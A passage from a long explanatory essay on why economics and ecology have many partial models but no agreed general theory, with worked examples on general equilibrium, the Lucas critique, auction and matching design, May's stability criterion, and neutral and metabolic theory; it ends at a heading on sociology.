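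The connection to scaling laws is looser. If the patterns in a deep linear network have strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the network learns them at times roughly proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the remaining loss falls approximately as 1 divided by the training time. Many separate S-shaped steps add up to a smooth power law. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that real scaling laws arise in a similar way, from many small pieces of knowledge, some much rarer than others. Cagnetta and colleagues note that theorists have proved versions of this for artificial tasks, but they themselves explain scaling laws through longer context instead of rarer knowledge. Nobody has shown how the two explanations fit together.

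No one can yet derive a scaling exponent from the theory of the edge of stability either. The central flow takes the loss surface as given and doesn't use the fact that it comes from a neural network, so it doesn't include the statistics of language. The theory of the data exponent does include them, but it assumes that training will find everything that can be learned from the data.

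## What did economics get from its search for a general theory?

Economics has come closer to a general theory than any other social science. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, there are prices that balance supply and demand in every market at once. The French economist Léon Walras had set out the problem eighty years earlier. Geanakoplos writes in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium* that Arrow and Debreu settled two of the oldest questions in economics. The theory starts from what individuals want and own, and economists hoped to use it to derive the behavior of whole economies.

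### Prices that balance every market

Take an economy with two people. A baker owns 10 loaves and spends half of his wealth on bread and half on cheese. A cheesemaker owns 10 cheeses and spends a quarter of her wealth on bread and the rest on cheese. A loaf costs 1. The excess demand for a good is the amount people want minus the amount there is:

| Price of a cheese | Cheeses wanted | Excess demand for cheese | Loaves wanted | Excess demand for bread |
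|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.75 | −1.25 | 15 | 5 |

Both markets balance at a price of 2. In every row, the excess demands, each multiplied by its price, add up to zero. In the last row, for example, 4 × (−1.25) + 1 × 5 = 0. This is Walras's law, and it holds because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth.

With two goods, it is easy to see why a balancing price exists. As the price of cheese rises, the excess demand for it goes from positive to negative without a jump, so it must be zero at some price. But with thousands of goods, a price change that balances one market can unbalance all the others.

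*Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu, 1975) outlines a proof that, for any number of goods, some list of prices leaves no shortages or surpluses. In the proof, an imaginary agency looks at the current excess demands and picks new prices that maximize their total cost, by putting all the weight on the goods with the greatest excess demand. A theorem from topology guarantees at least one list of prices that the agency has no reason to change. By Walras's law, the total cost of the excess demands at those prices is zero. If any good were in shortage, the agency could raise the total above zero by putting all the weight on that good, so there are no shortages. There are no surpluses either, because every price is positive and a surplus would make the total negative.

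The theory applies very widely because, as Debreu explains, economists can treat the same item as a separate good when it is delivered on a different date, in a different place or after a different event. An umbrella delivered in Boston next Tuesday if it rains is a different good from one delivered if it stays dry. This extends the theory to saving and insurance. Arrow and Debreu also showed that an equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The conditions are strict, however. For example, nobody can have the power to influence prices, and the existence proof can fail if large factories produce more cheaply than small ones.

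Debreu also points out that the model would fully explain the state of an economy if exactly one set of prices balanced its markets, but that theorists found this requirement too strong.

### Why total demand can take almost any shape

Suppose the baker and the cheesemaker have different tastes. The cheesemaker wants exactly 4 loaves and keeps the rest of her wealth in cheese. The baker wants exactly 2 cheeses and keeps the rest in bread. The markets still balance when a cheese costs 2 loaves, because the cheesemaker trades 2 cheeses for 4 loaves.

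If the price of cheese rises to 2.50, she needs to sell only 1.6 cheeses to get her loaves. The baker still wants 2, so there is a shortage of cheese and its price will probably rise further. If the price falls to 1.60, she has to sell 2.5 cheeses, which creates a surplus and pushes the price down further. In both cases the price moves away from equilibrium, although both people are acting rationally. A higher price makes cheese less attractive to buy, but it also makes anyone who owns cheese richer, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

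Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that an economy of perfectly rational consumers can produce any pattern of excess demand that changes smoothly with prices, depends only on relative prices, and obeys Walras's law. The result excludes prices close to zero and requires at least as many consumers as goods.

The argument starts with tests of whether one person's choices are rational. For example, a shopper who picks basket A when she could afford basket B should not later pick B when she can still afford A. Economists had worked out which patterns of individual demand pass such tests. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) describes how Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu then asked which patterns of total demand rational consumers could produce. Their proof splits a pattern of total demand into as many pieces as there are goods, so that each piece passes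 the tests for a single person. It then assigns each piece to a consumer whose tastes and possessions produce it. This is always possible because the theory puts almost no limits on what people may like or own.

*Still Dead After All These Years* (Ackerman, 1999) reviews later results that made the theory's problems worse. Kirman and Koch (1986) proved that nearly any pattern is possible even if everyone has the same tastes and people differ only in income. Saari (1992) found that an economy can be unstable even if every smaller group of its markets is stable. Arrow himself wrote in 1986 that in the aggregate, rational behavior "has in general no implications."

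Some economists have played this down. Ackerman quotes a graduate textbook that proves the theorem and then says that economists care more about equilibrium than about how things change. He also quotes Deirdre McCloskey, who thought such theorems had never told economists what they wanted to know, such as how big an effect is. Ackerman replies that advice based on an equilibrium is worthless if the economy won't stay near it. This is a strong point, but the theorem concerns what could happen with some set of tastes, and real tastes may be much more regular. Brown and Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory has testable implications if individual incomes can be observed as well as prices.

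General equilibrium theory is broad and rigorous, but it rules out too little to make useful predictions by itself. Economists who use it to study trade or pollution add specific assumptions about tastes and technology, and their predictions depend heavily on those assumptions.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Other economists worked from measurements. In 1958 A. W. Phillips reported that British wages since 1861 had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Many economists and officials came to believe that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting slightly higher inflation. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman warned in 1967 and 1968 that the lower unemployment wouldn't last, because people would learn to expect the inflation.

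Bryan, in *The Great Inflation*, gives the American figures:

| | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1% | 5% |
| 1974 | over 12% | above 7% |
| Summer 1980 | nearly 14.5% | over 7.5% |

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned the warning into a general argument. One of his examples is a model in which sellers know the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has gone up or whether all prices have. They produce more to the extent that the increase surprises them:

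output above normal = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here β is how strongly sellers respond to what they believe is a real improvement in their own price, and θ is the share of a price surprise that they attribute to such an improvement. Suppose θβ is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist using data from such a period will find a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, people will come to expect 4%, and output will return to normal.

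The slope can change too. Lucas derives

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expect. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to a quarter, so the same surprise has half the effect.

Lucas concluded that any change in policy will change the relationships that economists measured under the old policy. He did not deny that the forecasting models of his day worked well over short periods, but he argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

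The 1970s are a poor test of this argument, because Bryan also blames bad data and two oil crises, the first of which quadrupled the price of crude oil. Studies that look beyond that decade are more informative, but their results are mixed. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied more than a century of British and American data and found large shifts in wage behavior when the inflation process changed, around 1914 and in the late 1960s. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the American central bank's sharp turn against inflation in 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, although the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates did change. The critique is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting when, because people may need years to believe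 in a new policy.

### Forecasting records

In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested three leading models of exchange rates against a forecast of no change. When predicting the rate between the dollar and the German mark a year ahead, the typical error was about 13% for the no-change forecast and 16% to 19% for the models. The models did worse even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of variables such as interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

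Engel and Wu reported in 2024 that a standard exchange-rate model fits the dollar's movements well in this century, though it fitted them poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. They attribute the improvement to better monetary policy. But fitting past movements is easier than forecasting, and a model that works only under one kind of policy is open to Lucas's objection.

Many macroeconomists responded to Lucas by building models from the goals of households and firms, because they hoped those goals would stay the same when policy changed. Central banks now use such models, known as dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. The early versions usually had a single typical household, which assumed away the problem of adding up the choices of different people.

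In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a leading DSGE model on American data from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, using only information that forecasters had at the time. It forecast inflation and growth very poorly, but so did statistical methods and expert judgment. Edge and Gürkaynak argued that poor forecasts did not necessarily mean the model was flawed. If a central bank offsets every rise in inflation it can foresee, only the unforeseeable ones remain. In the same way, the outdoor temperature is little help in predicting the indoor temperature of a house with a good thermostat. This defense is reasonable, but it also means these years offered little evidence for the model.

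In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022. Inflation was 9% that April and reached 11.1% in October, largely because energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and found that its accuracy had worsened, though no more than that of comparable forecasters, and that the Bank's main model had significant shortcomings.

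Economists have sometimes done far better on narrower questions. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden's group studied how commuters chose between cars and buses and predicted that 6.3% would use the new trains. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden later said the group was lucky to come so close.

### Institutions built to fit the theory

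Economists had more success when they could write the rules themselves. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a license at 100 should bid 100. A lower bid can't reduce the price she pays, but it could lose her a license she might have had for 90, and a higher bid could make her pay 110. She doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so the theory needs only weak assumptions about people.

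In 1990 New Zealand used this design to sell rights to radio frequencies. One company bid NZ$100,000 but paid NZ$6, the second-highest bid. The theory was right about how to bid, but the government had set no minimum price and some licenses attracted very little competition.

The United States took more advice. Licenses for neighboring regions are often worth more together than apart, and a company that buys them one at a time may end up with only part of a network. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling all the licenses at once in repeated rounds, with no sale final until bidding had stopped on every license. The first such auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten licenses. Results still depended heavily on the details of each auction. In 2000 the sale of mobile phone licenses raised about €650 per person in Britain but only €20 in Switzerland, where only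 four bidders remained for four licenses.

Matching markets don't use prices to decide who gets what. Every year the National Resident Matching Program assigns new American doctors to tens of thousands of hospital training positions, using a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer City Hospital to Lake Hospital, each hospital has one position, and City prefers Ben. Ana applies to City, which holds her application but doesn't promise her the job. When Ben applies, City takes him and releases Ana. She then applies to Lake. The result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the match they got. Ana would still rather be at City, but City would not give up Ben for her.

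Alvin Roth discovered in 1984 that American hospitals had been using an equivalent method since the early 1950s, before the theory existed. He then looked for evidence that the method had lasted because it produced stable matches. Several British regions had set up their own matching systems for young doctors in the 1960s and 1970s. The two stable systems he examined, in Edinburgh and Cardiff, survived. Three unstable ones, in Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield, collapsed as doctors and hospitals made private deals. But two other unstable systems, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, also survived, so stability was not the only thing that mattered.

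In the 1990s the American program asked Roth to redesign its method, partly to handle couples who wanted jobs in the same city. A stable match may not exist when couples take part, so the original theorem no longer guaranteed one. Roth and Elliott Peranson tried their new method on past data and found a stable match every time. The program adopted the method in 1998. Economists have since used related methods to assign children to schools and to arrange exchanges of donated kidneys.

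### Natural experiments

Economists also found ways to measure the effects of policies with less theory. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighboring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. The standard model of a competitive labor market implied that New Jersey would lose jobs. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants before and after the increase, counting two part-time workers as one full-time worker:

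| Average workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.2 |

If restaurant employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, the minimum wage increase added almost three workers per restaurant. Critics who used payroll records found job losses instead. With better data, Card and Krueger concluded in 2000 that the effect was probably small, whether positive or negative.

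Such studies have become central to economics, and Card shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics for this kind of work. They can refute a confident prediction, but their findings can't be extended far on their own. A government can't infer from a small effect in New Jersey in 1992 what would happen if it doubled the minimum wage. To extrapolate that far, economists need a model of how employers behave.

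### Measuring a partial theory

Economists who rely on partial theories need to know how good each one is. A low error rate is not enough to go by, because some behavior is hard to predict with any theory. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

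The estimate of the lowest achievable error came from data in which many people faced exactly the same choice. With such data, the best possible prediction for each choice is roughly the average answer.

The 2019 working paper *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* tested two theories of risk on 179 Swiss students. The students looked at 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and stated the guaranteed payment they valued as much as each lottery. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number, which describes how a person values money. Prospect theory has four, and also allows for the way people misjudge probabilities.

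| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout of the lottery | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to each lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory reduced the error by only about a third, but that is nearly the largest reduction possible for a model that uses only the prizes and the odds. A more accurate model also needs information about the person. When the researchers sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few other lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell to about 55.

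Completeness varied widely between problems. A model of how people play an unfamiliar game was 67% complete on one set of games and 97% on another. The best model of how people imitate a series of coin flips was only 14% complete, so people's mistakes had a pattern that no existing theory had captured.

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit anything, as neural networks can fit random labels. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how badly a model fits invented data. A good theory should fit real behavior but fail to fit most invented patterns. Prospect theory can approximate many possible patterns for simple lotteries, so its 95% score is less impressive than it looks.

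Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran a harder test, comparing the economic theories with two machine learning methods on answers to similar lottery questions from 44 groups of people. Within a group, both machine learning methods predicted slightly better than both theories in 38 of 44 cases. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times that of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees.

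They then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. They divided each prediction error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest was sometimes as good as prospect theory but could be much worse.

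This was mostly because of the lotteries rather than the people. Thirty of the groups came from a study that asked nearly the same questions in 30 countries, and in those groups neither approach had a clear advantage in raw error. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference between the approaches with someone who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Fitted to this answer, expected utility theory predicts a value of about $10.80 for a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise. A decision tree trained on the same answer predicts $3 again, although the new lottery always pays at least $10.

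The gap shrank when the models learned from three groups instead of one, so far more data might close it. In 2025 Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted people's behavior better than existing psychological models, including on some kinds of task it had not seen. The result of Andrews and colleagues is best read as evidence that a theory can make up for a lack of varied data.

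### Rodrik's defense of many models

Dani Rodrik denies that the lack of a single working theory is a failure. In *Economics Rules* (2015), he describes economics as a growing collection of models, each of which isolates one mechanism and holds under certain conditions. New models usually cover situations that the old ones left out, rather than replacing them.

The minimum wage is an example of Rodrik's point. In a competitive market, a higher minimum wage costs jobs. But if one employer dominates a town, it may limit hiring because attracting one more worker would mean raising everyone's pay. With a moderate minimum wage, it already has to pay everyone that wage, so hiring another worker at the minimum doesn't raise the others' pay, and employment can rise. Both models are mathematically correct, and an economist has to find out which one fits the town. Rodrik advises checking a model's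 critical assumptions, the ones that would change its conclusion if made more realistic. He puts much of the blame for his profession's mistakes on economists who treat one model as the only one.

This defense describes well how economists reason at their best, but it depends mostly on choosing the right model, which Rodrik calls a craft as much as a science. With enough models to choose from, someone can find one that fits almost any outcome after the fact. The defense is therefore convincing only where economists can check the critical assumptions in advance, as when they design an auction and write some of those assumptions into its rules.

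## Why does ecology have many models and no agreed general laws?

Ecologists study how living things interact with one another and with their surroundings. Like economists, they have many models that each work under some conditions. But they have never had a central theory with the standing that general equilibrium once had in economics.

Lawton (1999), in *Are There General Laws in Ecology?*, argued that ecology has plenty of laws if a law is a widespread tendency, but hardly any that are always true. Most ecological rules are contingent, meaning they take the form "if A and B hold, X happens, but if C and D hold, Y happens", and their usefulness depends on how many such conditions there are.

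Ecologists can generalize about single species because, although there may be ten million species on Earth, their populations change in only a few basic ways, such as settling at a level, cycling or fluctuating chaotically. Communities, the sets of species that live together in one place, are much harder to generalize about. Lawton spent twenty years studying the insects on one patch of bracken in Yorkshire, which had between 15 and 19 species each year. He found that common species tended to stay common, that ants restricted which kinds of insects could live there, and that competition between the insects had no detectable effect. But he saw no way to predict which processes would matter in an unstudied community. Another ecologist, Thomas Schoener, had proposed sorting communities by twelve properties, such as body size and the harshness of the environment. Even if each property had only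 two possible values, there would be 4,096 types of community.

Lawton expected clearer patterns at larger scales, where local details average out. Rainfall and temperature, for example, roughly determine whether a region is desert, tundra or tropical forest. He compared the number of species in local communities with the number in the surrounding region. If competition firmly limited how many species could live together, the local number should level off as the regional number grows. In at least 23 studies, the local number kept rising in proportion to the regional number, while 15 papers reported a curve, sometimes only a slight one. This was a rough count of studies that used varied methods. Lawton admitted that he couldn't tell in advance which pattern a new community would follow.

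### Generality, realism and precision

Ecologists could try to include every relevant detail in their models. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that this might take 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Even if a computer could solve the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to a person. Levins argued that modelers have to simplify, and that they can't maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. He described three strategies:

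| What modelers give up | Example |
|---|---|
| Generality | Fishery biologists measure one fish population and forecast its numbers |
| Realism | Physicists solve simple predator–prey equations that leave out age and time lags |
| Precision | Levins himself predicted only whether one quantity rises or falls with another |

Because every model contains false assumptions, Richard Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. If they all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He used three models to argue that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions.

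Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that changing a model, such as by adding a variable, can improve all three qualities together. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, agreed but said he had denied only that all three could be maximized together. A badly designed car can be made both faster and more fuel-efficient, but among the best designs, faster cars usually use more fuel. The reply is sound, though it makes the claim hard to test, because nobody knows how close today's models are to the limit. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on how well models represent the world and have neglected the practical trade-offs that modelers face.

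### When is a large community stable?

In 1972 Robert May, who had trained as a physicist, showed that complexity doesn't necessarily make an ecological community stable. Until the 1970s many ecologists had believed that it does, partly because energy can reach a predator by more routes if the predator has many kinds of prey.

His model starts with S species near an equilibrium. If xᵢ is how far species i is from its normal abundance, then

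dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ bᵢₖ · xₖ

The first term pulls each species back to its normal level, and the sum adds the effects of the other species. Species k affects species i with probability C. If it does, bᵢₖ is a random number, positive or negative, of typical size σ. If it does not, bᵢₖ is zero.

Each species is therefore affected by about SC others. If all of them are disturbed by about 1, their effects mostly cancel, and the total is about σ√(SC). This is the same cancellation as in a wide neural network with random weights, which theorists also study with random matrices. The pull back to normal has a strength of 1, so a large community is almost certainly stable if

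σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, 100 species give 0.95 and 200 species give 1.34. The limit is 111 species.

Since rainforests and coral reefs exist, May concluded that real communities must differ from random ones in ways that stabilize them. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) quotes his advice to look for the "devious strategies" responsible. He suggested that division into blocks might be one. Random communities of 12 species with 15% of the possible links are almost never stable, but when the same number of links is confined to three separate groups of four species, about 35% are stable.

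Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how the limit depends on the kind of interaction. When rabbits multiply, foxes do too, and the extra foxes bring the rabbits back down. When two species compete, a rise in one depresses the other, which then does less to hold back the first. Predator–prey pairs therefore dampen disturbances, while pairs that harm or help each other amplify them. For normally distributed strengths and the values of C and σ above, Allesina and Tang's formulas give these limits:

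| Interactions | Largest stable community |
|---|---|
| Half competition, half mutual benefit | 41 species |
| Random | 111 species |
| Predator and prey | 841 species |

The limit for predators and prey rises further as the strengths of the interactions become more equal, and in principle it can disappear. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) nevertheless says that such amendments have changed the numbers in May's rule but not its basic conclusion that too much complexity causes instability.

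Real food webs don't show the expected pattern. In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) studied 116 food webs from seas, lakes and land. For each web, they calculated how strongly the species would have to limit their own numbers to keep the whole web stable. This measure had no relationship with the number of species or the share of possible links that existed, and σ√(SC) accounted for only 4% of its variation.

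They then altered the webs to find out why. Real webs have many weak interactions and a few strong ones. After they replaced these strengths with normally distributed ones, σ√(SC) accounted for 64% of the variation. It accounted for 20% when they instead removed the link between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator. The evidence is indirect, because the interaction strengths came from models that assume equilibrium and often lump many small organisms together.

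The result also conflicts with Allesina and Tang's finding that having mostly weak interactions makes predator–prey webs less stable. They had changed the interaction strengths in otherwise random webs, and suggested that weak interactions might help stabilize webs when combined with the structure of real ones. May's criterion has therefore been most useful as a baseline. Its derivation is exact, but it applies to a hypothetical community, and ecologists have learned most from working out why real communities differ from it.

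### Neutral theory

Stephen Hubbell proposed a more ambitious theory in 2001. He assumed that species at the same level of the food chain, such as the trees in a forest, have equal chances of giving birth, dying, spreading and forming new species. In his theory, some species are common and others rare purely by luck.

Matthews and Whittaker (2014), in *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution*, describe the model. A region always contains the same number of trees, J. When one dies, another takes its place at once. With a tiny probability v, the newcomer belongs to an entirely new species. Otherwise it is the offspring of a randomly chosen tree. Each species' numbers drift up and down until it dies out, and new species replace the lost ones. The balance depends on one number:

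θ = J · v / (1 − v)

Because v is tiny, θ is almost exactly J · v. With a billion trees and a v of 50 in a billion, θ is about 50. In a large sample from the region, the expected number of species with n trees is about θ/n when n is small, so about 50 species should have a single tree, 25 should have two and 5 should have ten. Modelling a local forest requires one more number, m, the probability that an immigrant from the wider region replaces a dead tree. If m were zero, one species would eventually take over the forest by chance.

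Hubbell tested the theory on 50 hectares of rainforest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where researchers had counted every tree and shrub with a stem more than a centimeter thick. The predicted abundances fit well, which was striking because the theory ignored the known differences between the species.

But a good fit to such a curve is weak evidence, because ecologists have published about 30 models of species abundance and several produce similar curves. McGill's *A test of the unified neutral theory of biodiversity* (2003) found that Hubbell's curve generally fit no better than the lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which ecologists had used for decades. Chave's *Neutral theory and community ecology* (2004) replied to the critics that tests had exposed problems in early versions of the theory but had not ruled out the latest ones. Matthews and Whittaker add that the best-fitting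 values of θ and m can be biologically unrealistic.

Changes over time are a harder test, because random births and deaths alone change a large population slowly. In 2014, Ryan Chisholm and colleagues analyzed more than 4,000 tree species in 12 forests over periods of 6 to 28 years. The populations fluctuated widely, in a way that suggested environmental changes such as droughts and fires were the cause, rather than random births and deaths.

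Few ecologists now treat neutral theory as a literal description of nature. *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography at Age Ten*, a review Hubbell himself coauthored with Rosindell and Etienne, presents the theory as a source of null models. Ecologists can use these models to calculate what chance would produce before they credit a pattern to natural selection.

### Metabolic theory

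James Brown and colleagues started from energy instead. Their metabolic theory of ecology, published in 2004, gives the rate at which an organism uses energy as

B = b₀ · M^(3/4) · e^(−E/kT)

M is body mass, T is body temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. E is the energy needed to start typical reactions in a cell, about 0.65 electronvolts, and b₀ is a constant fitted to a group of organisms. The power 3/4 comes from an earlier argument about blood vessels and similar networks. If a network branches to reach the whole body, ends in tubes of a fixed size and wastes as little energy as possible, the energy it delivers grows in proportion to M^(3/4).

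A 200-kilogram pony has 10,000 times the mass of a 20-gram mouse. By the formula, it uses 1,000 times as much energy, or a tenth as much per gram. A fish in water at 20 degrees Celsius uses about 2.5 times as much energy as the same fish at 10 degrees. The theory extends to populations. If two species of different sizes have the same food supply, the larger one should be rarer, with abundance proportional to M^(−3/4). Populations of large animals should also grow more slowly.

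These predictions are often roughly right over large differences in size, but researchers dispute the exponent. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour found a value close to 2/3 for mammals after allowing for body temperature, which would mean that the pony uses only 464 times as much energy as the mouse. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that no single exponent fits mammals of all sizes. One species can also be many times more abundant than another of the same size, so the theory is a poor guide to how many mice live in a particular field, even though it is a good guide to the difference between mice and elephants.

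### The case for simple theories

In *On Theory in Ecology* (2014), Marquet, Allen and colleagues counted 78 named theories in the ecological literature, many of which were really hypotheses or models. They argued that ecologists should concentrate on "efficient" theories, which start from first principles and make many predictions for each measured or fitted number. Two of their main examples are neutral theory and metabolic theory, and Hubbell and Brown are among the paper's sixteen authors.

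Another example is the maximum entropy theory of ecology. It takes a few totals, such as the area of a site and the number of species and individuals there, and assumes that everything else is as random as those totals allow. With no further adjustment, it predicts how many species are rare and how the number of species grows with area. Its predictions have often been accurate, but less so in places that are changing quickly, such as after a disturbance.

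Marquet and colleagues say that when such a theory fails, the failure shows which missing process to look for next. This is a reasonable way to use a baseline, but it can protect a theory from refutation, since any mismatch can be attributed to something missing. Efficiency is also different from predictive power. Their example of an inefficient theory predicts that when species compete for a limited nutrient, the winner will be the one that can keep growing at the lowest concentration. It gives the outcome of experiments in advance, but researchers must first measure at least three numbers for every combination of species and nutrient.

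### Is ecology explaining less?

Low-Décarie, Chivers and Granados (2014), in *Rising complexity and falling explanatory power in ecology*, looked for signs of progress by using a computer program to extract P values and R² values from more than 18,000 articles. Researchers use P values to judge whether a result could be due to chance. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a statistical model accounts for, such as how much of the difference in algae between lakes goes with differences in phosphorus. *Is ecology explaining less and less*, a news story about the study, reports that the articles came from three journals and went back to 1913, and that the average number of P values per paper had doubled to about 10. The average R² fell steadily.

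The blog Ecological Rants accepted that papers contain more P values but questioned whether such statistics can show that ecology explains less. The doubt is justified because ecologists may have settled the easy questions first, and an experiment in a laboratory tank will usually give a higher R² than a survey of a forest. The study shows that newer papers tend to report weaker relationships, but ecologists as a whole may still understand more than they used to.

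Stefan Linquist and colleagues tested Lawton's pessimism more directly in *Yes! There are resilient generalizations (or "laws") in ecology* (2016). They used meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, to see whether effects held across different kinds of organisms and habitats, allowing for exceptions. Many did, including effects in communities. Linquist had already argued in *Against Lawton's contingency thesis* (2015) that Lawton relied on the wrong kind of evidence. For example, two lakes can contain different species for historical reasons, yet adding a large predatory fish may still reduce the algae in both.

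This is a good answer to the claim that communities have no useful regularities, but a list of dependable effects isn't a general theory. *General Unificatory Theories in community ecology* argues that even if there are laws about communities, ecologists lack a theory of how to combine them when several apply at once. A manager may know that predators reduce grazing and that fertilizer increases plant growth, but still not know what will happen to a particular lake that gets both.

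### What natural selection leaves open

Biologists have one powerful general theory, that of natural selection. Selection shaped every species that ecologists study, and Lawton lists it with the laws of thermodynamics among the few universal laws underlying ecology. But he points out that nobody could use these laws to predict the existence of kangaroos. The results of selection depend on which mutations happen to arise and which other species are around, and those species are evolving too. Selection is a little like gradient descent in deep learning, which is also a simple procedure whose results depend on the material it works on.

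With extra assumptions, selection does give some precise predictions. Ronald Fisher used it in 1930 to explain why most species have about as many males as females. In a population of 20 males and 80 females, the average male has four times as many children as the average female, because every child has one father and one mother. Parents who produce more sons will have more grandchildren, so sons will become more common until the numbers are equal and the advantage disappears. The argument assumes, among other things, that sons and daughters require the same effort from their parents. It doesn't predict how many animals there will be, which is what ecologists usually need to know.

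### Models that managers use

Fishery managers can't wait for a general theory. A standard starting point is the logistic equation, in which a fish stock of N tonnes grows each year by

r · N · (1 − N/K)

K is the size at which the stock stops growing, and r is its growth rate when the stock is small. If K is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the stock grows fastest at 50,000 tonnes, adding 10,000 tonnes a year. A fleet can take that much indefinitely, but if it takes 12,000 tonnes every year, the stock will eventually collapse. Real assessments also include the ages of the fish and much else, and managers have to estimate the numbers separately for each stock. Levins described this strategy as giving up generality.

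Fisheries theory has a mixed record. In the 1980s Canadian scientists overestimated the cod stock off Newfoundland, and the government closed the fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed. Ray Hilborn and colleagues reported in 2020 that the stocks scientists assess, which supply about half of the world's reported catch, were on average growing and above their target levels. In 2024 Graham Edgar and colleagues compared older assessments of 230 fisheries with later ones and found that the older ones had often overestimated the size of overfished stocks. The theory works best where managers have good data and can limit the catch.

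Lawton describes two other successes. Dick Potts and his colleagues built a model of the grey partridge, a declining game bird, that correctly predicted its numbers in Britain under different kinds of farming and predator control. Lake managers have cleared water of algae by adding fish that eat other fish. The smaller fish become scarce, the tiny animals they eat multiply, and those animals eat the algae. Lawton notes that this method depends on a short food chain with only a few important species, even though a lake has hundreds.

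Theory has been less decisive for nature reserves. Ecologists have long known that larger areas contain more species, roughly according to

S = c · A^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant, and z is often about 0.25. In the 1960s Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson explained the number of species on an island as a balance between arrivals and extinctions. Wilson and Daniel Simberloff tested this by killing all the insects and spiders on several tiny mangrove islands in Florida. Within about a year most of the islands had nearly as many species as before, but often different ones.

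In 1975 Jared Diamond used the theory to argue that one large reserve is better than several small ones with the same total area. Simberloff and Lawrence Abele replied a year later that the theory doesn't settle the question. If a large reserve would hold 100 species, the equation gives about 84 for a reserve half the size. Two such reserves together hold more than 100 species if they share fewer than 68, but the equation doesn't predict how many they share. Conservation planners now often use programs such as Marxan, which choose a set of sites from maps of where each species lives.

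## What did sociology do after grand theory failed?

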